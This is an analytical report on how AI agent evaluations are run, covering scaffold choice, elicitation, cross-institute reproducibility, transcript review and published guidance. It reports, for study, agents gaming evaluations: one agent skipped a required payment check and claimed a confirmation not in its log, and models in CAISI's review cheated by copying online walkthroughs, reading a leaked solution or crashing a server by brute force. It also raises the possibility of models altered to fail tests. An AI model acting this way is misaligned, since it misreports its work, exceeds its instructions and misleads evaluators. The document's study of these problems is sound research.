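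Repeat attempts at the same task often had different results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. The repeat-run correction is meant to remove this kind of variation.

### Was it the model, the scaffold or the task?

The transcripts help explain why the models failed, although the same symptom can have several causes. The rates below come from the baseline runs.

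| What the transcripts showed | Model E | Model F | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning nearly identical to the previous step | 55.3% of attempts | 3.6% of attempts | Mostly the model |
| Same tool call three or more times in a row | 28.9% of attempts | 12.4% of attempts | Mostly the model |
| Abandoned the task | Under 10% of failures | About 40% of failures | The model and the scaffold's give_up tool |
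| Called a tool that didn't exist | 2% of attempts | 33% of attempts | The model, or the software that reads its tool calls |
| Error messages suggesting a broken environment | 13% of failures | 40% of failures | The task, though the search probably overcounts |

In the example that Seah and colleagues print, Model E wrote that it was giving up because the system didn't respond to its tool calls, and then wrote out a call to give_up. On the next turn it did the same again. The scaffold evidently hadn't acted on the call, so in this attempt, at least, the repetition began with a failure of the link between model and scaffold, even though repeating a failed plan sounds like a limit of the model.

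Model F's transcripts contain similar signs. The model abandoned one task after writing that it had "repeatedly failed to generate a valid tool call". Most of its calls to non-existent tools were to one named "unknown", which could be a label that the software gave to calls it couldn't parse. UK AISI had suggested the code that translates the models' output into Inspect's format, and if all three teams used it, any fault in it would have affected them all. Such a fault can't explain most of the failures, because only 6.3% of tasks for Model F and 2.8% for Model E had errors in more than half of their tool calls.

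Model F's frequent quitting is the clearest candidate for a scaffold effect. On PaperBench, o1's score nearly doubled with OpenAI's IterativeAgent, a scaffold that had no tool for ending the task, though its prompts had changed too. The obvious test would have been to remove give_up, but the teams removed the shell and Python instead. Removing give_up might not have raised scores much on Cybench, since Model E rarely quit and still gained little from its extra tokens. It could have made more difference on InterCode, where Model F succeeded in more than half of its attempts.

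Some failures came from the tasks themselves. In about half of the InterCode runs, the agent hit an error because a file was missing, damaged or of the wrong type. One task told the model to use encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py, and Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten attempts. A directory listing in the same transcript showed the right name, so a stronger model would probably have recovered. In another task, the sandbox couldn't reach an online file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten attempts.

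Internet failures occurred in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. But "hard" only means that the models solved the task less than half the time. The broken connection may have made these tasks hard, or the models may have tried the internet only when they were already stuck.

The last row of the table is the least reliable. It comes from a search for phrases such as "Timeout", which can also appear when the model's own script runs for too long. The search found three times as many faults for Model F as for the other model, even though both worked in the same environments, which suggests that it did not count only environmental faults.

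### What institutes with the same scaffold can check

When several teams run the same software, a gap between their scores that is too large to be chance means one of them has set something up differently. This is hard to check any other way. UK AISI makes the same argument for Inspect Cyber, its standard way of packaging hacking tests, because differences in implementation make results hard to reproduce and verify.

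If the software parses a tool call incorrectly, it does so for all three teams, and an exit option that leads Model F to quit has the same effect in all three teams' tests. The teams' scores would still match. By the formula for shared error, three such teams provide little more information than one about how far the score lies below the model's best.

Varying the prompt slightly does not solve this problem. The new prompts asked for more careful reasoning but did not address missing files, unread tool calls or the give_up tool, and they left the loop, the tools and the handling of long conversations unchanged. A scaffold with a serious weakness in any of these could pass the test easily. UK AISI acknowledges that more substantial changes might have had more effect. Earlier exercises in the series had concluded that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

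Results on InterCode show how much a larger change can move a score. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported 95% on its capture-the-flag tasks, where earlier work had reached 29% and 72%. They used prompting, tools and several attempts per task. The extra attempts explain part of the gain, and the three teams may not have used equally good models. Still, a team that reworded the 29% agent's prompt and saw little change could easily have concluded that 29% was a solid result. Their agent design was also plain, so the 95% result supports UK AISI's view that a simple loop can do well if somebody sets it up carefully.

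### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

In 2026, Singapore's and Korea's AI safety institutes agreed on the main features of the scaffold and the scoring, then built their test environments separately to see whether building them separately affected the results. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe 12 routine office tasks, six designed by each institute, in which an agent had to handle sensitive information with no attacker involved. In one, the agent had to email a meeting summary to both companies that attended, leaving out a note about possibly suing one of them.

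Both institutes used a ReAct loop, the same three models and the same scoring criteria, with ten runs per task and model. A fourth model played the user and judged the results. Singapore ran in-house software with a limit of 60 steps, while Korea used Inspect with a limit of 150 messages. In Singapore's version, the agent and the simulated user took turns, whereas in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore used mock or local servers for tools such as email and calendars, and Korea used live or local ones.

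The table gives the percentage of runs that met every correctness criterion. Singapore excluded runs that didn't finish within its limit, and the figures in brackets count them as failures.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore | C | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Korea | A | 71.4 (66.7) | 70.0 |
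| Korea | B | 74.5 (68.3) | 66.7 |
| Korea | C | 65.4 (56.7) | 50.0 |

On Singapore's tasks, Model B came first in Singapore's runs and last in Korea's. The 23-point gap between the two scores is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, even after accounting for its being the largest of six gaps. Most of the other gaps are small. On Korea's tasks, much of the apparent difference comes from Singapore's rule of leaving out unfinished runs. When those runs count as failures, no gap is above 7 points.

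The institutes agreed much more closely on safety. On Singapore's tasks, Model B met every safety criterion in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, far ahead of the other two models in both. The highest rate of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe for any model was 58.3% in Singapore's runs and 35.0% in Korea's.

Baek and colleagues didn't try to find out which difference between the environments caused Model B's gap, and too many things differed for the scores alone to show it. The judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs, and for Model B on Singapore's tasks they agreed with the judge on 61 of 61 criteria in Singapore's runs and 59 of 61 in Korea's.

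Evaluators who both write "we used a ReAct agent" may therefore rank the same models differently, which is a reason to share the exact code. But if Korea had run Singapore's code, the two institutes would probably have agreed that Model B was the most accurate on Singapore's tasks, and nobody would have learned that its lead depended on the environment. Both institutes used the same kind of loop, so even their separate implementations did not test how the agents would perform in a different one.

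Reading the transcripts revealed problems that the totals didn't show. In Singapore's runs of a task about a delayed delivery, Models A and C met every correctness criterion, but none of those runs was fully safe. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked the payment button, skipped the check required by the browser tool's instructions, and claimed to see a confirmation that isn't in the log. It then added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. The simulated user could also mislead the agent, in one case by making up a confirmation number for a booking the agent had said it couldn't verify.

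### UK AISI reads 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI applied this kind of reading to its own hacking tests on a much larger scale. Nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, each made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. The scaffold was a ReAct loop in Inspect with a shell, Python, two tools for examining compiled programs and a tool for submitting flags. Models could submit any number of flags. An attempt ended when the model found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

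The researchers first read failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything that looked like a bug or a lack of elicitation. They then used a program to count the messages, tool calls and reasoning tokens in all the transcripts. Finally, they searched for refusal phrases and had another language model check individual messages for statements such as "the task can't be solved". Checking one message at a time was more reliable than giving the checker a whole transcript. One such check on 90 failed attempts cost about £30.

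The worst fault affected a model labelled B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals, typically entered through the tool for submitting flags. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A pass rate would have counted all of this as a failure to hack. According to its documentation, react()'s current measures against refusals would miss most of these refusals because they were made through tool calls.

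Refusals would lower B4's score more if they were concentrated on certain tasks than if they were spread at random, because UK AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If B4 could solve a task on half of its serious attempts and refused 30% of the time at random, it would still solve the task at least once in ten tries about 99% of the time. But it would fail any task it refused on every attempt. The refusals seem to have been at least partly concentrated, because B4 hardly used the shell or Python on seven of ten tasks that no model solved. UK AISI thinks B4's true pass rate may be much higher than the measured one.

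Other models had trouble working within the loop. For B1, B2 and B3, fewer than 75% of messages included a tool call. The scaffold replied to each of the rest with a reminder to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the conversation. In attempts at unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of these models' messages claimed that the task was impossible, asked the user for more information or gave the user instructions. UK AISI suspects that a different prompt would have helped. Two models from the other developer used very few reasoning tokens although the researchers had set reasoning to "high". The transcripts can't show whether those models reasoned little despite the setting or never received it.

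Different methods also found different faults. The message-by-message check found almost nothing wrong with B5, one of the newest models, but a simple search of all the transcripts found a refusal phrase in 10% of B5's attempts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. The check covered far fewer transcripts and measured the share of messages with faults, so a few refusals in a long attempt would barely have changed the result.

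Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used language models to search its old logs for solutions that broke the rules. On Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 and o3 had sometimes solved challenges by looking up published walkthroughs online, and that agents had discovered one solution in a configuration file left in the environment by mistake. On another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a specific flaw, but instead sent it random data until it stopped responding. Successful cheating was fairly rare, but it can't be detected from the pass rate alone.

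CAISI's automated reviewers became more accurate when given each task's intended solution, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Without it, they often mistook legitimate but unexpected solutions for cheating. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several reviewer models and had people confirm each reported case of successful cheating. These steps reduce false alarms, but some cheating could still have gone unnoticed.

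### Strategies that never reach the transcript

A transcript records what the model did with the scaffold it had. Reading it can suggest a remedy, such as a warning after the third identical tool call, but can't show how many more tasks the model would solve with that remedy. UK AISI states that its data don't show which faults would disappear with a different prompt or agent design.

Some scaffold weaknesses are hard to spot in transcripts. UK AISI's scaffold passed the model's earlier messages and the tool results back to it, but not its earlier reasoning. More than 75% of B5's messages had no text beyond the tool call, so at each new step it would have seen its past commands with hardly any record of why it had chosen them. If that made B5 lose track of its plans, a reader would see it change direction for no apparent reason and might well blame poor planning. The scaffold also ended an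 attempt when the context window filled up, instead of letting the model continue from a summary.

Reading transcripts may therefore become less useful for finding shortfalls as models improve. A4, the newest model from its developer, used tools reliably and rarely refused or asked for help, so its transcripts would give a reader little reason to suspect that the scaffold was holding it back. But they can't show what A4 would have done with a separate planner, helper agents or a way to continue past a full context window.

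## What published guidance recommends

Published advice on testing AI agents is mostly expert judgement. It usually comes from people who have run many evaluations, but they have rarely tested whether following it brings a score closer to a model's full ability. They also disagree about whether evaluators should use one common scaffold, run several and compare the results, or look for the strongest.

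### AISI's elicitation protocol

The UK AI Security Institute published a summary of its elicitation protocol in July 2025, after a team spent two months standardising how its research groups run elicitation experiments. The protocol is a checklist. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep information about the final test tasks from leaking into their tuning. They then fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking for chain-of-thought reasoning.

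AISI lists scaffolds and multi-agent setups among the elicitation techniques, so researchers who follow the protocol fully would try alternatives to a default scaffold. But an evaluator could easily keep react(), try every prompt they could think of and feel they had been thorough, without changing the loop or the handling of long conversations. That is roughly what happened in the 2025 joint testing exercise, where new prompts didn't help and nobody tested a different loop.

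AISI's researchers also share negative results with each other to avoid repeating failed experiments. Publishing those results would help outsiders too. AISI's claim that a ReAct agent is hard to beat by hand-tuning would be much more persuasive with a list of the scaffolds that failed to beat it.

The protocol also accounts for who might misuse a model, since attackers differ in skill, expertise and computing budget. A plain scaffold might represent an unskilled attacker fairly well, although even such an attacker can download a more elaborate scaffold like Claude Code.

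AISI ended its summary by calling for common tools, shared norms and places to exchange results. In June 2026 it followed up with an Engineering Playbook, which explains how to build the infrastructure around Inspect, including secure sandboxes and access to models, so that other evaluators can start without building everything themselves. None of the playbook's five parts is specifically about elicitation, so AISI seems to have shared more about how to run tests than about which scaffolds work.

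### METR's way of sorting failures

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines aim for a score that reflects what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. METR's reasons are that someone could steal or modify the model, that users will try many approaches evaluators can't foresee, and that a developer might have altered the model to fail the particular tests.

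Evaluators start by giving the model the best available scaffold. At a minimum, it should allow step-by-step reasoning, provide a command line and handle tasks too long for the context window. An unmodified react() doesn't meet this minimum, because it supplies no command line and ends the run when the window is full. Nearly every evaluator adds a command line, so the inability to handle long tasks probably matters more, at least for models with small windows.

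Evaluators then run the agent on a set of development tasks and sort its failures into three groups:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the token budget left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
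- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that could do harm elsewhere. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

On the final test, evaluators correct every spurious failure but leave the real ones in the score. When a failure is a tradeoff, they can either correct it during the final test or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept whatever failures remain.

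METR lets evaluators correct a spurious failure by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, or by counting the run as a success. Counting it as a success can overstate ability. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, refuses in 20 and fails in 20 for other reasons. Counting the refusals as successes gives a success rate of 80%. If the model would have solved the refused tasks as often as the others (60 of 80), rerunning them without refusals would give 75%.

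A failure can also move from one group to another as scaffolds improve. METR's examples of real failures include difficulty compressing a long task's history into the context window. That may have been hard to fix in 2024, but an Inspect user can now turn on compaction with a setting. An evaluator who followed the 2024 examples literally would leave a shortfall in the score that is now easy to reduce. METR does not seem to have revised the guidelines as of August 2026.

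METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. Its best idea for finding shared blind spots is for evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally for another team to then try. A team that ran the same default scaffold would be a poor choice for this check.

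### AISI's bounty for better scaffolds

In November 2024, less than two months after Inspect's first built-in agent appeared, AISI offered to buy or license state-of-the-art scaffolds from outsiders. It wanted scaffolds that improved performance on planning, execution and coding tasks, so that it would not underestimate the most advanced models. Entrants had to build their scaffolds to run in Inspect. The common framework was thus meant to make it easier to try several scaffolds, and AISI evidently didn't think its own default was enough to measure the upper limits of a model's ability.

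AISI extended the first deadline to 14 December because interest was higher than expected, and finished work was due by 15 March 2025. It does not seem to have announced an outcome, and none of the posts listed on its blog up to late October 2026 appears to be about the winners. AISI may be using some of the scaffolds privately, but outsiders can't tell whether any beat the default, or by how much. Even a short table of results would have been useful evidence for both the quality and blind-spot hypotheses.

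### NIST and the international network

In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST, which includes CAISI, released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, explains that the guide covers both language models and agents and that its practices are voluntary. The draft has sections on choosing objectives, running the tests and reporting the results. In comments on the draft, Princeton University researchers argued that accuracy alone is not enough and that reliability should be a separate objective.

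The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK and the US, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guide, which still cited the NIST draft, recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings used to produce those answers depends on their goal, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are poor evidence of what the model could do with a better one. The same reasoning supports using a common scaffold for some purposes and different scaffolds for others.

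The Network leaves agent testing, including scaffold design, out of the guide's scope and refers readers to the NIST draft, a METR protocol and academic papers. It recommends frameworks such as Inspect because they reduce the risk of bugs and make results easier to replicate, but this recommendation does not extend to Inspect's default agent.

The guide also recommends, crediting AISI's protocol, that evaluators use a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, and that they not look at the final tasks while tuning. With 100 tasks, that could mean 5, 70 and 25. A score of 50% on 25 tasks has a standard error of 10 points, so the evaluator would have little chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. The Network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share. An evaluator who used an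 existing scaffold unchanged could skip tuning and keep nearly all the tasks for the final result.

### One scaffold, several, or the best

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that scores can't be used to compare models unless the scaffold is known. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. If two developers each use their own scaffold, a five-point difference between their scores could easily come from the scaffolds.

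Zhang and colleagues accept either fixing one specified scaffold for every model or running every model in every scaffold and reporting how often the ranking changes. They concede that any standard scaffold suits some models better than others, and they call for disclosure rather than a universal scaffold.

Some published guidance also claims that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often affects scores as much as the choice among leading models. The evidence is mixed. Many of the supporting examples are cases where someone found a better scaffold, which are more likely to be published than failed attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues attributed much less of the variance to scaffolds than to models. Even if the claim is wrong, scaffolds are still worth disclosing because their small effects can reorder closely matched models.

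*The case for several scaffolds.* In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Michael Hardy and colleagues recommend running the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. Their analysis explains why. When there are so many tasks that sampling error is negligible, the reliability of a model ranking is

reliability = M / (M + S/k)

where M and S are again the variances due to the models themselves and to how well they suit particular scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. In the invented example where one scaffold gave a reliability of 0.64, two would give 0.78 and three 0.84. Most of the gain comes from the second scaffold. The formula treats the scaffolds as independent draws from those in use, so two plain loops with similar weaknesses would gain less.

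*DCAS* (2026), a paper on training models to work across coding scaffolds, argues that published scores typically come from the scaffold a model was trained in, and that developers should report at least one score from a different scaffold. It notes that the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next already report several. An evaluator who starts from a neutral default lacks a score from the developer's own scaffold and should add one.

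METR's guidelines recommend that evaluators with several versions of a scaffold use the one that performs best. Evaluators can run every version, or run a few and explain why they expect those to do best. The aim is to estimate full capability, and the best score is a better guide to that than the average.

Even the best single scaffold may miss a lot. In *ReCreate*, only 52 of the 300 software issues were solved by all five scaffolds. The best scaffold missed 37 solvable issues, and the other four each missed between 65 and 82, though chance explains some of these misses. To judge whether a model can do a particular dangerous task, evaluators should use the best result on that task, not the result from the scaffold with the highest average.

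A strong scaffold can also supply part of the solution. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) found that its agent produced plans with a weak scaffold and working methods for selecting data with a strong one. The paper points out that an open task tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a heavily scaffolded task tests whether it can carry out and adapt a given method. It proposes reporting scores at several levels of help, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline. For dangerous abilities, the right level depends on what an attacker would already know.

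These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Suppose that model X scores 50% under the default scaffold and 70% under a rival, while model Y scores 55% and 60%. An evaluator comparing the models under the default should report that Y leads by 5 points. One asking which model is better in general should report that the answer depends on the scaffold. One assessing danger should report that X can reach at least 70%. All three reports would be correct, but a reader who saw only the first would probably think Y was the more dangerous model.

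### A combined design for 100 tasks

A single evaluation can partly answer all three questions. The evaluator runs the default scaffold on all 100 tasks. Before seeing any results, the evaluator draws 40 of those tasks at random, runs a rival scaffold on them and reruns the default on them. Each run has the same token budget. The table shows the cost for one model, with invented results.

| Scaffold | Runs | Solved on the 40 sampled tasks |
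|---|---|---|
| Default, first run | 100 | 20 |
| Default, repeat run | 40 | 20 |
| Rival scaffold | 40 | 27 |
| Total | 180 | |

Suppose the default scaffold's first run failed 20 of 40 sampled tasks. The rival solves 11 of those 20 and a repeat run of the default solves 4, so an estimated 7 of the rival's solves are due to the change of scaffold. The rival and the repeat run also each fail 4 tasks that the first run solved, so these failures cancel out. The rival's gain is therefore 7 tasks out of 40, or 17.5 percentage points.

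Assuming a plausible overlap between the runs, the standard error of that estimate is about 8 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 point to about 34. A sample of 40 tasks could reveal a gap as large as the ones Opus 4.7 showed on the GAIA questions, but it would usually miss a gap of 5 points. Running the rival and the repeat on all 100 tasks would take 300 runs and cut the standard error to about 5 points.

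The sample has to be random. If the evaluator reran only the tasks that the default scaffold failed, the results could include tasks that only the rival solves but none that only the default solves, so the rival would look better than it is.

The evaluator then publishes the default's score on all 100 tasks, both scaffolds' scores on the sample, and the result of the repeat run. Other evaluators can compare the default's score with their own. Readers who care about maximum ability can use the higher score, though its uncertainty is larger. If the rival looks much better, the evaluator can run it on the other 60 tasks, bringing the total to 240 runs. The rival's score on those fresh tasks is a fair estimate of its performance.

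When comparing several models, the evaluator should use the same 40 tasks for all of them and report whether their ranking changes between scaffolds. Five models would take 900 runs. The scaffold compared with the default could be each developer's own, which would come closer to each model's best performance, or a single one for all models, which would make it easier to see whether the ranking depends on the default.

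### Cost

The combined design takes 80% more runs than testing the default alone. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, that is about $330 per model instead of $184, but runs of 50 or 100 million tokens would cost far more. An evaluator limited to 100 runs could still test the default on 56 tasks, then use the other 44 runs to test a rival and do a repeat run on 22 of those tasks. The standard error of the default's score would rise from 5 points to about 6.7. That loss of precision seems worth accepting for some chance of finding a large shortfall, though a sample of 22 would reveal only very large ones.

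Evaluators can also save money by running fewer tasks or stopping early. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced subset of tasks from the nine HAL benchmarks would cost $19,000 to run, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set, and would rank models about as reliably. AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops evaluations once the estimates are precise enough.

A simple scaffold of a different kind may be enough for a first check. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compares scores in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with a much richer scaffold. Connecting a different scaffold properly can take more staff time than the runs themselves, as bugs in Inspect's bridge have shown. The Network's guide leaves open what evaluators with few resources should prioritise.

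### Overfitting and selective reporting

A scaffold tuned on the tasks that produce the final score can overfit to them. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the final ones as a warning sign, and suggests checking with a less heavily tuned agent. The combined design avoids this problem if the rival scaffold comes from elsewhere and the evaluator runs it unchanged.

Evaluators could also try five scaffolds and report only the one with the highest score, even if that score was partly luck. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plans in advance and explain any later changes, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. An evaluator measuring a model's maximum ability can't know in advance which scaffold will score highest, but can register the list of candidates and the rule for choosing among them.

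Carro and colleagues worry that developers will report whatever makes their models look good. In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score makes a model look better, so a developer would have a reason to stop at a weak default scaffold. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators may not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower the total score.

### Publishing strong scaffolds

An evaluator who builds a much better hacking scaffold and publishes it could help attackers. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* wrote that evaluators either miss capabilities and create false confidence, or publicly work on making models more capable. Someone replying doubted that better commercial scaffolds would add much on SWE-bench-style tasks. That would make the dilemma less serious for those tasks, but it is little evidence about hacking.

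The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* notes that publishing evaluations and methods lets outsiders check and improve them, though they may contain dangerous information. An evaluator with a private scaffold could publish the score, the token budget and a general description of the scaffold, and share the code only with other government institutes. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the result, but they would know that the default scaffold's score was too low. Evaluators that use Claude Code or Codex don't have to keep the scaffold secret, because attackers already have it.

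### Keeping trends over time

AISI keeps its simple scaffold because a fixed scaffold lets evaluators follow a trend. The combined design also allows this, since it runs the same default on every task each time. Evaluators would also have to fix the version of Inspect, because its updates have changed react(). When a change is unavoidable, they can run a few models on both the old and new versions, as METR did when it moved from Vivaria to Inspect.

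The rival scaffold's scores would show whether the default was distorting the trend. Suppose that over a year the best model's score rises from 40% to 50% under the default, and from 45% to 70% under the best rival. The default alone would show 10 points of progress, while the best score an attacker could get had risen by 25 points. Part of that 25-point rise could come from better rival scaffolds, and rerunning the older model in the newer scaffold would show how much.
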